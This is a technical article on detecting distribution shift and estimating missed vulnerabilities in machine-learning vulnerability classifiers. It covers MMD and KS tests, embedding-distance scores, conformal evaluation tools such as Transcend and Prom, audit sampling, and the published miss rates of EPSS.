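Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* that tests on one feature at a time cannot detect a change in how features occur together. For example, half the functions in both the reference set and the new code might handle pointers, and half might read network data. If the two rarely occur in the same function in the reference set but usually do in the new code, both shares stay the same even though the new code is riskier.

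To catch such changes, a team can compare embeddings, the vectors of numbers into which a model converts each function. One common test is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a measure k of how similar two vectors are:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The first two terms are the average similarity within the reference set and within the new batch, and the third is the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To see how large the MMD can get by chance, the team mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD for each split.

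Pullu and colleagues tested several methods on 137.5 million rows of data from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, into which they had inserted artificial changes. A fast approximation of MMD detected 80.4% of the strong changes, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The KS test, run on each column separately, raised an alarm every time, even when nothing had changed. The researchers attribute this to columns that behaved like identifiers, combined with how they sampled the two sets. A monitor for code could fail in a similar way if its inputs included commit numbers or dates, which always differ from earlier ones.

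### How many functions does a test need?

With a very large reference set, the KS test is significant at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of new functions the team tests together.

| Functions in the window | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 |

The gap of 0.15 in the example would be significant with 200 new functions but not with 50. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) used the KS test on language models' outputs and reported a median gap of 0.10. The samples ranged from 50 to 10,000 tokens, and 65% of the results were significant. In some experiments, even 10,000 tokens were not enough to detect the difference reliably.

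The PSI formula does not account for sample size, so a fixed threshold can produce many false alarms in small windows. With ten bands and 50 new functions, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18.

Larger windows detect smaller changes but take longer to fill. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. Detection generally improved with size, although one method worked well even with 16. A project that changes 20 functions a day needs ten days to fill a window of 200, and developers may act on many wrong labels in the meantime.

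A large window can also hide a small amount of very unfamiliar code. If a team imports a library of 40 functions and tests them together with 960 familiar ones, the library can't cause a gap of more than about 0.04, which is just too small to be significant. The team would be more likely to notice the change if it tested the library separately, so it makes sense to group new code by project or directory as well as by date.

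Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level will raise about 18 a year even if nothing changes. The same problem arises when a team tests each of the 768 numbers in a CodeBERT embedding separately. *Failing Loudly* uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 768 tests and a window of 200 functions, this raises the smallest significant gap from 0.096 to about 0.16, so the team gets fewer false alarms but is more likely to miss a real shift.

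### Alarms without extra misses, and misses without an alarm

A monitor can detect a shift even when the classifier misses no more vulnerabilities than before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that practitioners monitor changes in the data as a substitute for performance, although the two are only weakly correlated. For example, if a project adopts an automatic formatter, the layout of every function changes and a sensitive monitor raises an alarm. But in Risse and Böhme's experiments, adding white space lowered the classifiers' accuracy by less than one point on average.

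The cause may also lie in the team's own software. If the script that extracts functions starts to cut them short, the classifier receives different inputs even though the project's code hasn't changed. The team then needs to repair the script, whereas new code might require retraining the classifier. *MAGDiff* (2023) argues that even a shift that hardly affects accuracy can be worth investigating, because it can reveal a wrong assumption or a change in how people use the model.

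Some methods also estimate a model's performance on the new data. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to the labelled reference examples that resemble the new data. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of the flaws in functions that parse text and 50% of those in functions that manage memory. If the reference set contains equal numbers of both and they are equally likely to be vulnerable, its recall on that set is 70%. If 80% of the new functions manage memory and the rest parse text, the estimated recall on the new data is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%.

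The estimate is right only if the mix of functions is the only thing that has changed. Leest and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. When they changed the mix of customers, importance weighting estimated the F1 score to within 0.01 on average. When they simulated a fault that set half the customers' activity to zero, the error was 0.16, larger than the 0.09 from assuming that performance had not changed. In vulnerability detection, weighting also cannot represent a kind of flaw that is absent from the reference set.

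Misses can also increase without triggering an alarm. If a developer adds a caller that passes numbers from the network to the unfixed `get_value`, the function becomes exploitable, but a monitor that examines each function separately receives the same input for `get_value` as before.

Because vulnerabilities are rare, the absence of an alarm is even less informative. In the earlier codebase of 100,000 functions, the fall in recall from 0.80 to 0.30 moved only 250 scores below the threshold, or 0.25% of the total. If the score distributions differ by no more than this at any other score, a KS test needs about 295,000 functions to detect the change. A chi-squared test, which compares the number of flagged functions with the expected number, would need only about 31,000. However, it would also raise an alarm if recall stayed the same and the false-positive rate fell from 5% to 4.75%. Similarly,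 when Pullu and colleagues altered only 0.29–0.57% of the rows, neither of their two most scalable tests could reliably detect the change.

Unfamiliar code usually changes the scores and embeddings of safe functions as well as vulnerable ones. Because nearly all the functions a monitor measures are safe, an alarm is indirect evidence about missed vulnerabilities.

### Distance from the training data

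A batch test also doesn't show which functions a reviewer should check. To choose them, a team can measure how far each new function is from the training data and send the most distant ones to a reviewer. The most complete test of this idea on vulnerability classifiers is the October 2026 study by Ievtushenko and colleagues at the University of Koblenz.

The researchers assembled 8,065 patched pairs of C and C++ functions from three datasets, including PrimeVul and TitanVul, and set aside 845 pairs for testing. These included the unseen projects, 2024 vulnerabilities and unfamiliar fixes described earlier, as well as random pairs and pairs with familiar fixes. They identified unfamiliar fixes by clustering the changed lines based on their character sequences.

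CodeBERT converted each function into an embedding. Raw embeddings tend to point in similar directions, which makes unrelated functions look alike. The researchers corrected for this with a transformation called whitening:

z(x) = (Λ + εI)<sup>−1/2</sup> U<sup>T</sup> (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the raw embedding of function x, and μ is the average embedding in the training data. U contains the directions in which the training embeddings vary, Λ contains how much they vary in each one, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula gives every direction about the same spread, so common differences in coding style no longer dominate the comparison.

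The distance score is

OOD<sub>k</sub>(x) = 1 − (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> cos(E(x), E(n<sub>i</sub>))

where E(x) is the whitened embedding and n<sub>1</sub> to n<sub>k</sub> are the k training functions most similar to x. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Using only the nearest neighbour worked best. If its cosine is 0.51, for example, the score is 0.49, which is typical of familiar code in this study.

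The best version used the third of CodeBERT's twelve layers, without fine-tuning, and separated unfamiliar from familiar functions with an average AUROC of 0.739. Fine-tuning adapts the last layers to distinguish "vulnerable" from "safe" code, which seems to remove information about how familiar the code is. The researchers selected this version from many combinations of settings by its results on the same test groups, so 0.739 is probably somewhat too high.

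They then sorted the 1,690 test functions by distance into ten bins of equal size. The accuracy of a fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier fell from 0.834 in the nearest bin to 0.479 in the farthest, and its false-alarm rate on fixed functions rose from 17% to 63%. If each bin contained about as many vulnerable functions as fixed ones, the classifier missed roughly one in six vulnerabilities in the nearest bin and two in five in the farthest.

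Distance was nevertheless a poor guide to individual errors. Its AUROC was only 0.593, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong prediction had a larger distance than a randomly chosen correct one 59% of the time. CodeBERT's distances were even worse at identifying the errors of the larger Qwen2.5-Coder, with an AUROC of 0.556. But the larger model's confidence stayed near 0.8 throughout, so distance still gave some warning that confidence did not.

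If a team accepted only the labels in the three nearest bins, it would have to check the other 70% of the functions some other way. Even then, 28% of the accepted labels would be wrong, compared with 39% of all labels.

### New projects, later vulnerabilities and different weaknesses

The classifier did not do worst on the most distant code. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which the classifier flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the fixed one. Random guessing would achieve 25%. The pair counts are calculated from the published percentages.

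| Test group | Pairs | Average distance | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs and familiar fixes | 398 | about 0.49 | 39.5% |
| Unfamiliar fixes | 178 | about 0.65 | 22.5% |
| Unseen projects | 148 | about 0.65 | 18.9% |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 | 121 | 0.705 | 19.8% |

Accuracy was lowest on unseen projects, at 0.517, compared with 0.574 on the 2024 vulnerabilities. The classifier flagged 50.7% of the fixed functions in the unseen projects as vulnerable. On average, fixed functions in these projects were closer to the centre of the vulnerable training examples than to the centre of the fixed ones.

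Ievtushenko and colleagues report that the 2024 vulnerabilities had the highest miss rate, 0.455. They conclude that teams should prepare for false alarms in new projects and for misses in later code, but their other figures do not quite support this contrast. Every group contains equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, so the unseen projects' accuracy of 0.517 and false-alarm rate of 0.507 imply a miss rate of about 0.459. With so few pairs, that is effectively the same as the 2024 rate. The other three groups together had a miss rate of about 0.30, so a team that moves a classifier to a new project should expect more misses as well as more false alarms.

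The type of weakness also mattered, even when the distance was nearly the same. Functions that free the same memory twice had an average distance of 0.655, and the classifier missed 53% of those that were vulnerable. For errors involving null pointers, the miss rate was only 32%, but the average distance was 0.659, so a single distance threshold would treat both types alike.

The study's data contains none of the unrelated harmless code that makes up most of a real program, because half of its functions are vulnerable and the other half are fixed versions of them. The researchers shortened pairs longer than 1,500 characters by keeping the lines that the fix changed and up to eight lines around them. This kept the flaw in the model's input, but a team scanning new code couldn't do the same because it doesn't know where the flaw is. The accuracy and the distances could be different for whole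 functions.

Calculating a distance takes less than 5 milliseconds per function, so a team could do it for every function it scans. The team could also use a KS test to compare a whole batch of distances with reference distances from familiar functions, as *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) does with a related score. The reference functions have to come from outside the training set, because a training function is its own nearest neighbour and has a distance of zero.

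A team that uses a commercial LLM auditor can't measure how far new code is from the auditor's training data, because that data is secret. But it can use a separate model, such as CodeBERT, to measure how far the new code is from the code on which the team tested the auditor. If the distance is large, the recall measured in that test may not apply to the new code, even if the auditor's developer trained it on similar code. The Koblenz study did not test this method.

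### Conformal evaluation

Conformal evaluation compares each new prediction with predictions on a calibration set, which consists of examples with known labels that the developers did not use for training. The developers first choose a nonconformity score, a number that is higher for examples that fit a label less well. For the label "safe", the score can be the classifier's estimated probability that the function is vulnerable.

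The p-value of a prediction is the share of calibration examples with the predicted label whose nonconformity score is at least as high as the new one:

p = |{i : y<sub>i</sub> = ŷ and a<sub>i</sub> ≥ a<sub>new</sub>}| / |{i : y<sub>i</sub> = ŷ}|

Here, ŷ is the predicted label, y<sub>i</sub> is the true label of calibration example i, and a is the nonconformity score. A low p-value means that few calibration examples fit the label as badly as the new one does. The team rejects predictions with a p-value below a chosen threshold and sends them for another check.

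For example, ten safe functions in the calibration set might have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60. If the classifier labels a new function safe with a score of 0.45, only one of the ten scores is at least as high, so the p-value is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the team rejects the label and somebody reads the function. The same happens to `get_value`, whose score of 0.41 also gives a p-value of 0.1.

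A vulnerable function with a score of 0.01 falls below all ten calibration scores. Its p-value is therefore 1, the highest possible, and the team accepts the wrong label. With this choice of nonconformity score, p-values put the functions labelled safe in the same order as the original scores, apart from ties, so the method, like recalibration, can't identify a confident mistake.

Researchers developed conformal evaluation for malware, which its developers keep changing to avoid detection. The first such system was Transcend, which Barbero and colleagues later revised and tested on about 259,000 Android apps. They trained a classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it on each month from 2015 to 2018. Without rejection, its F1 score fell below that of random guessing within a year. When they set the rejection thresholds to reject less than 15% of predictions during calibration, two of the three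 versions of the revised system kept F1 above 0.8 on the accepted apps for two years.

Over the whole test period, one version raised average F1 from 0.48 to 0.83, while thresholds on the classifier's ordinary probabilities raised it only from 0.46 to 0.53. This advantage is surprising because the classifier was linear. In the researchers' illustration for linear classifiers, the p-values depend on an app's distance from the decision boundary, as ordinary probabilities normally do. Part of the gain may therefore come from the choice of thresholds.

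Barbero and colleagues also found that F1 was zero for the rejected apps in these two versions, and conclude that all of those predictions would have been wrong. But an F1 of zero shows only that the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware. Correctly cleared apps do not count towards F1, so the score does not show how many harmless apps the system rejected unnecessarily.

"Transcending Transcend" criticises the original test of Transcend because it simulated change over time by combining two separate collections of apps. By one measure, the difference between those collections was more than three times the difference between the training data and the later months in the paper's own test, which made the change easier to detect. Tests of shift detectors for code could have the same weakness if the "new" functions come from a different dataset with its own formatting and labelling.

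Rejecting labels may create more review work for code than for malware. In the malware study, the system rejected about 26 apps a day, and the researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. If a team rejected 15% of the labels in a codebase of 100,000 functions, reviewers would have to read 15,000 functions, which would take more than six months at 80 a day. Barbero and colleagues also recommend treating a rise in the share of rejected labels as a sign that the classifier is getting worse.

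### Adding distance to conformal evaluation

*Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) presents Prom, a tool that adapts the method to code. The paper illustrates the need for it with two flaws in which a program frees the same memory twice. In the first, from 2012, a single function calls the same clean-up routine twice. The second, from 2023, occurs only when several threads run the routine at the same time. A classifier that learned from examples like the first would probably not recognise the second.

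Prom compares each new function with the most similar half of the calibration set, or with the whole set if it has fewer than 200 examples. It then multiplies each calibration score by a weight that falls with distance:

w<sub>i</sub> = exp(−‖v<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>new</sub>‖² / τ)

Here v<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>new</sub> are the feature vectors of the calibration example and the new function, and τ is a constant set to 500 by default. The new function's own score stays the same. If the new function is far from all the calibration examples, their scores shrink, so fewer of them exceed the new function's score and the p-value falls.

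The next table applies this to the vulnerable function with a score of 0.01, assuming for simplicity that it is equally far from all ten calibration functions.

| Squared distance | Weight | Weighted scores of at least 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.135 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.018 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | 0.007 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the team would reject the last two labels despite the classifier's confidence. The result depends heavily on τ. If squared distances are typically around 10, the default τ gives a weight of 0.98, so the weighting has almost no effect.

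Distance weights also don't help when a vulnerable function closely resembles safe ones. The unfixed `get_value` differs from the fixed version by a single comparison, so the two have nearly the same feature vector. If the fixed version is in the calibration set and the classifier is confident that the unfixed one is safe, Prom is likely to accept the "safe" label.

By default, Prom calculates p-values with four nonconformity scores. It also uses the number of labels that remain plausible to estimate how certain each prediction is. Each of the four methods votes on whether to reject the prediction, and Prom follows the majority.

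### Did Prom solve the problem?

Wang and colleagues tested Prom on several vulnerability models, including LineVul. They trained the models on code from 2013 to 2020 and tested them on code from 2021 to 2023. Average accuracy on the later code was 13.5%. Prom flagged every wrong prediction (100% recall). After the researchers relabelled up to 5% of the flagged examples and retrained the models, accuracy rose to 72.5%, about 95% of its level on familiar code.

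The dataset behind these figures contained 4,000 vulnerable functions, about 500 of each of eight types. The models seem to have been choosing among the eight types, although the researchers describe the task as predicting whether a function is vulnerable. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the models were hardly better than chance. If every function was vulnerable, the experiment measured how often the models confused one type with another and could not measure how often they labelled vulnerable code safe.

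Flagging every wrong prediction is also easy when 86.5% of predictions are wrong. A tool that flagged everything would have 100% recall and 86.5% precision. Prom's precision averaged 86% over the study's five tasks, but the researchers show its precision on the vulnerability task only in a chart, without stating the number. Unless that precision was clearly above 86.5%, the result is not evidence that Prom could tell the wrong predictions from the few correct ones.

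Relabelling does improve accuracy, but the gain does not depend much on which examples Prom chooses, since about 43 of every 50 randomly chosen predictions would also have been wrong. The rise from near chance to 72.5% is also surprising for so few labels. It may be because the earlier and later examples differed in some simple, systematic way, such as their source or format, which the models could learn quickly.

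Most vulnerability classifiers choose between two labels, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Prom is less effective on such tasks because two probabilities contain less information than eight. Their only two-label task was to predict whether a program would run faster on a CPU or a GPU. Prom again caught every wrong prediction, but only 58% of its decisions to accept or reject were correct, and its average F1 score was 0.74. Prom may have rejected nearly every prediction, because a tool that rejected all of them would get almost the same results, with an F1 of 0.73, if 58% of the models' predictions were wrong.

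Before relying on such a tool, a team can compare the p-values of its correct and wrong predictions on labelled data, which Barbero and colleagues call an alpha assessment. For missed vulnerabilities, the team would compare vulnerable functions that the tool predicted were safe with functions that are safe. If the p-values of the two groups largely overlap, no threshold will separate them.

Retraining only on rejected predictions leaves the same gap as retraining only on flagged code. To correct mistakes like the vulnerable function with a p-value of 1, the team also needs to label some of the functions whose predictions the monitor accepted.

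## How can missed vulnerabilities be counted, and what do operators do in practice?

To count misses, a team needs correct labels for some of the code that the classifier labelled safe. Experts can read a random sample of that code. The team can also run known vulnerabilities through the system, check old predictions against flaws that outsiders disclose later, or compare its results with an independent tool's. These methods are all outcome monitoring, which estimates real error rates, whereas a test for shift shows only that the code or the scores have changed.

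### Reading a random sample of "safe" code

The team draws a random sample from all the functions labelled safe, and reviewers decide whether each one is vulnerable. Reviewers need access to the rest of the program, because the answer often depends on a function's callers. Multiplying the vulnerable share of the sample by the number of functions labelled safe gives an estimate of how many vulnerable functions were missed.

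Misses are so rare that a small sample usually contains none. In the earlier codebase of 100,000 functions, a classifier with a recall of 0.80 labelled 94,625 functions safe, and 100 of them, or about 0.11%, were vulnerable. The probability that a sample of n functions contains no vulnerable ones is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the vulnerable share. For a sample of 1,000, that is about a third, so a team could spend weeks reading code and find none of the 100 vulnerabilities.

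An empty sample still sets an upper limit on the share. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which an empty sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The next table applies this to the 94,625 functions. The reviewing time is based on an assumed 10 minutes per function, which is how long it takes to inspect one alarm at Tencent. Reviewing a function without an alarm to start from could take longer.

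| Functions reviewed, none vulnerable | Upper bound on vulnerable share | Upper bound on misses | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 2,800 | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 280 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 95 | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 28 | 1,667 hours |

To show that the share is below 0.1%, a team therefore needs about 3,000 reviews that all find no missed vulnerabilities. If the true share is 0.11%, the chance of that result is only about 4%. The chance is 50% if the true share is about 0.023%, or 22 misses in the whole codebase.

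Smaller audits can still detect a large drop in recall. If recall falls from 0.80 to 0.30, the average number of vulnerable functions in a sample of 1,000 rises from 1.1 to 3.7. A team that raises an alarm when it finds three or more would notice the drop about 71% of the time. If recall stayed at 0.80, about 9% of its audits would raise a false alarm.

All these figures assume that the reviewers are always right. If they recognise only 60% of the vulnerable functions they read, the bound rises to 3/(0.6n), and the team needs 5,000 clean reviews instead of 3,000. The team can estimate the reviewers' recall by mixing known vulnerable functions into the sample without telling them which ones. Reviewers who wrongly flag 1% of safe functions would also report about 10 false findings for every real one in this sample, so a second person should confirm each finding before the team counts it.

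### Sampling more where misses are likely

The team can save work by reviewing a larger share of the functions that it suspects most, such as those with scores just below the threshold or those far from the training data. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If group h contains N<sub>h</sub> functions and reviewers find x<sub>h</sub> vulnerable ones among the n<sub>h</sub> they read, the estimated number of misses is

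M = Σ<sub>h</sub> N<sub>h</sub> × (x<sub>h</sub> / n<sub>h</sub>)

In this invented example, recall has fallen to 0.30, and 350 vulnerabilities are among the 94,875 functions labelled safe. The most suspicious tenth of those functions contains 80% of these missed vulnerabilities.

| Group | Functions | Misses | Reviewed | Functions represented by each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold or unfamiliar | 10,000 | 280 | 400 | 25 |
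| All others | 84,875 | 70 | 600 | about 141 |

If reviewers find 11 vulnerable functions in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate is 11 × 25 + 1 × 141, or about 416 misses. Without the weights, the estimate from 12 findings in 1,000 reviews would be about 1,140, more than three times the true number.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next, is about 129 misses for the uneven sample. With a simple random sample of 1,000, it would be about 182, and reducing it to 129 would take about 2,000 reviews, twice as many as the uneven sample needs.

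This saving depends on a good guess about where the misses are. If they were spread evenly over both groups, the standard error would be 212, larger than with the simple sample, although the estimate would still be right on average. The guess in the example is probably too optimistic when functions are grouped by distance from the training data. In the study by Ievtushenko and colleagues, misses were much less concentrated in the most distant functions than the example assumes.

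The team also has to include the second group, because it contains the confident mistakes. Even if the 600 reviews there find no vulnerabilities, the upper bound is still 0.5% of the group, or about 420 functions.

### Running known vulnerabilities through the system

Planted cases avoid the problem of rarity, because the team knows that every one is vulnerable. The team might take the fixed version of `get_value`, delete the check `index >= 0`, and submit the function on a test branch that never ships. It could also resubmit old versions of functions that contain flaws outsiders found. The cases should pass through the whole live system, including the script that extracts functions, the classifier, the threshold and any filter. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal that the script had started to cut functions short.

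Testing a classifier with planted vulnerabilities takes far fewer cases than a random audit. With 20 planted vulnerabilities, a classifier flags 16 on average at a recall of 0.80 and 6 at a recall of 0.30. If the team raises an alarm whenever the classifier flags fewer than 12, it will be wrong about 1% of the time at either recall. Measuring recall precisely takes more cases. If the classifier flags 80 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 71% to 87%.

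Planted cases can also show whether confirmed flaws fell from 400 to 150, as in the earlier example, because the classifier is missing more of them or because the code has become safer. If the classifier now flags 6 of 20 planted cases, its recall is probably near 0.30. The estimated total is then 150 / 0.30, or 500 flaws, of which the classifier missed about 350.

That conclusion holds only if the planted flaws resemble the real ones, and they may be easier to detect. People plant mistakes they can think of, and deleting a check may leave traces, such as a variable the function no longer uses. Old public vulnerabilities may have been in the training data, especially that of a large language model. The team's own records are also biased if the same classifier selected the code that people reviewed. Each planted case should come with its fixed version, so that a system that flags everything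 doesn't get a perfect score.

### Checking old predictions against later disclosures

When someone discloses a vulnerability in code that the classifier has scored, the team can check whether the classifier flagged that code. Over time, the share of disclosed vulnerabilities that the classifier had flagged gives an estimate of recall. Researchers call this backtesting, and it requires the team to keep every score with its date, the model version and the exact code.

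If the team didn't keep the scores, it can run the old model on the old code, as long as it excludes information that became available later. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026), which covers models that predict attacks, sets a decision time for each vulnerability and admits only evidence that was public by then, because attacks produce online discussion that reveals they happened. Similarly, training data that include the later fix can reveal the vulnerability to a model that scans code.

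Using the classifier also distorts the count. At a recall of 0.80, the team finds and fixes 400 of its 500 vulnerabilities, so outsiders can disclose only the remaining 100. Suppose they disclose 20. The classifier labelled all 20 safe, so a backtest on outside disclosures alone gives a recall of zero. If the team adds the 400 it fixed, recall appears to be 400 / 420, or about 0.95, because 80 misses are still undiscovered. A fairer test would take a release from before the team started using the classifier and score it with a model trained only on earlier data.

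Disclosures are also slow and uneven. A flaw that curl's developers fixed in 2026 had been in the code since 2001. Researchers search popular, exposed programs more than internal ones, so a backtest is least informative about code that outsiders never examine.

### Comparing the results with an independent search

A second tool or a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a running system with permission, can uncover flaws that the classifier missed. If the second search is independent of the classifier, the classifier's recall is roughly the share of the second search's confirmed findings that the classifier also flagged. Suppose the classifier found 150 vulnerabilities and the second search found 60, including 18 that the classifier also found. The estimated recall is 18 / 60, or 30%, so the estimated total is 150 / 0.30, or 500 vulnerabilities. Ecologists use the same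 calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

The estimate is too favourable if both searches find the same easy flaws. For example, half of the 500 vulnerabilities might be easy and half hard, with each search finding 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each search then finds 150, a recall of 30%, and about 65 vulnerabilities are found by both. The calculation gives a recall of 43% instead of 30%, and a total of 346 instead of 500. Two language models with similar training could easily have this problem.

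A penetration test is more independent because it uses a different method, but it usually produces few comparable findings. It covers only what the testers can reach, and some of its findings may be weak passwords or wrong settings, which a code classifier isn't meant to detect. If the test finds 10 relevant code flaws and the classifier had flagged 3 of them, the estimated recall is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%.

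### How EPSS counts its misses

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a well-documented security model with published miss rates. It estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a catalogued vulnerability within the next 30 days, so that organisations can decide what to fix first. It doesn't look for flaws in code. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the scores daily.

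The developers of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) can count misses because they soon learn which vulnerabilities were attacked. Companies with large networks of sensors record attempted attacks and share the data. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of version 3. The developers trained it on data up to 31 October 2022, scored the published vulnerabilities as they stood on 1 December, and counted the attacks over the following 30 days. They call recall "coverage", precision "efficiency" and the share of vulnerabilities selected "effort".

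At a threshold of 0.36, version 3 selected 3.5% of the vulnerabilities, with 67.8% coverage and 78.5% efficiency. That coverage implies that it missed about 2,500 of the nearly 8,000 vulnerabilities attacked that month. Lowering the threshold to 0.088 raised coverage to 82% and the share of vulnerabilities selected to 7.3%. An organisation can therefore choose its miss rate by deciding how much work it can do.

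But coverage counts only observed attacks. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors, which mostly match known patterns, can't detect an attack for which nobody has written a pattern. The sensors also monitor internet-facing networks more than medical devices, cars or industrial equipment. If EPSS gives low scores to vulnerabilities that attackers exploit there, its published miss rate will not include them.

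Outside researchers have tested EPSS against a different record, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructed the scores that vulnerabilities had 30 days after publication, selected the top 5%, and checked which vulnerabilities CISA added to the catalogue over the next 180 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the highest monthly score that each of the catalogue's 1,226 entries had received before CISA listed it.

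For version 4, Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives the figures of the company that now develops the model. The results depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Outcome counted | What EPSS selected | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, Jacobs and colleagues | Observed attacks within 30 days | Top 3.5% | 67.8% |
| Version 3, Jacobs and colleagues | Observed attacks within 30 days | Top 15% | 90.4% |
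| Version 4, Empirical Security | Observed attacks within 30 days | Top 6% | about 75% |
| Version 4, Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 | KEV listing within 180 days | Top 5% | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Version 4, Martinuz and Ceravolo, early 2026 | KEV listing within 180 days | Top 5% | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Scores from 2021 to 2024, Koscinski and colleagues | KEV listing | Any earlier monthly score of at least 0.5 | 19.9% |

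The lower figures don't prove that the developers exaggerated. Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded vulnerabilities already in the catalogue at the time of the decision, whereas the developers' test included old vulnerabilities with a long record of attacks, which are easier to predict. The samples are also small. If the cases were independent, 3 of 11 would be compatible with a true share from 6% to 61%.

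Koscinski and colleagues' figure of 19.9% includes 275 vulnerabilities that had no score before their listing. Excluding these would raise the figure to about 26%. A missing score is still a practical failure for anyone who relies on EPSS, but it needs a different fix from a score that was too low. A cut-off of 0.5 is also much stricter than selecting the top 5%.

One vulnerability in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, CVE-2025-68613, shows why the date of a score matters. Its EPSS score was 0.035 seven days after publication and 0.638 after 30 days. CISA listed the vulnerability in March 2026. A backtest using the later score would overstate the warning available to a team deciding in the first week.

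Outsiders know less about how the model works. A member of the EPSS group wrote on the website of CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, that the process is opaque and the group has no formal oversight of the model's development. But FIRST archives each day's scores, so anyone can test the predictions without access to the model. A company that runs its own classifier could allow the same kind of check by storing its scores.

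### Retraining, and a change in the data supply

EPSS publishes new scores every day but new models much less often. Version 3 began producing scores in March 2023, version 4 in March 2025 and version 5 in June 2026. Between releases, the scores changed because the information about each vulnerability changed. Empirical Security says version 3's accuracy "slowly and just slightly degraded" over its two years. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. Testing both versions on the same data is a sound way to decide on a replacement, although these are the developer's own figures.

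A new model may also need a new threshold. Empirical Security's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage* notes that the relationship between thresholds, effort and coverage shifted between versions 3 and 4, after the developers added thousands of vulnerabilities used in ransomware and other malware. In a 2024 study that Tenable summarises, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 raised coverage from about 60% to 80%. A team that keeps its old threshold after an update could therefore miss more vulnerabilities even though the new model is better.

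EPSS also depends on other organisations' data. The National Vulnerability Database adds product names, severity scores and weakness types to CVE records. About 1,300 of the 1,477 input variables in EPSS version 3 came from this database, most of them vendor names. In early 2024 the database fell behind in adding this information. By 27 March, 3,364 of the year's 6,884 new records lacked product data, according to Securin's *Missing in Action* (2024).

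This sudden change in the model's inputs affected the newest vulnerabilities and could have raised the miss rate for them. The number of missing variables doesn't show by how much, because a few inputs, such as published attack code, may matter more than hundreds of vendor names. Empirical Security does not say how much of version 3's decline came from the missing data. As a backup, version 4 uses information from the organisations that assign CVE numbers.

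In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, said it would no longer routinely add its own severity score when another organisation had supplied one. Martinuz and Ceravolo say their data don't establish that this policy had any effect, but they did find that the source of a score can matter. When they ranked vulnerabilities by severity instead of by EPSS, the top 5% contained 5 of the 40 that CISA later listed. When they excluded severity scores from outside the database, the top 5% contained only 1.

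### Microsoft's classifier of bug reports

Microsoft's system classifies written bug reports, first by whether they describe a security problem and then by how serious the problem is. In 2020, Microsoft said that its 47,000 developers generated nearly 30,000 bugs a month and that the system correctly distinguished security bugs from others 99% of the time. VentureBeat reported that it identified critical security bugs 97% of the time.

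Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the miss rate. A classifier that is 99% accurate on 30,000 reports a month makes about 300 errors. If 5% of the reports, or 1,500, concern security, recall could be anywhere from 80%, if all the errors are misses, to 100%, if they are all false alarms.

Microsoft's experts monitored the average number of bugs and manually reviewed a random sample to check the model while it was in use, according to ITPro's *Microsoft AI can detect security flaws with 99% accuracy*. Microsoft also retrained the model automatically, but a security expert had to approve the data first, according to a company post quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft is using machine learning to identify security bugs during software development*.

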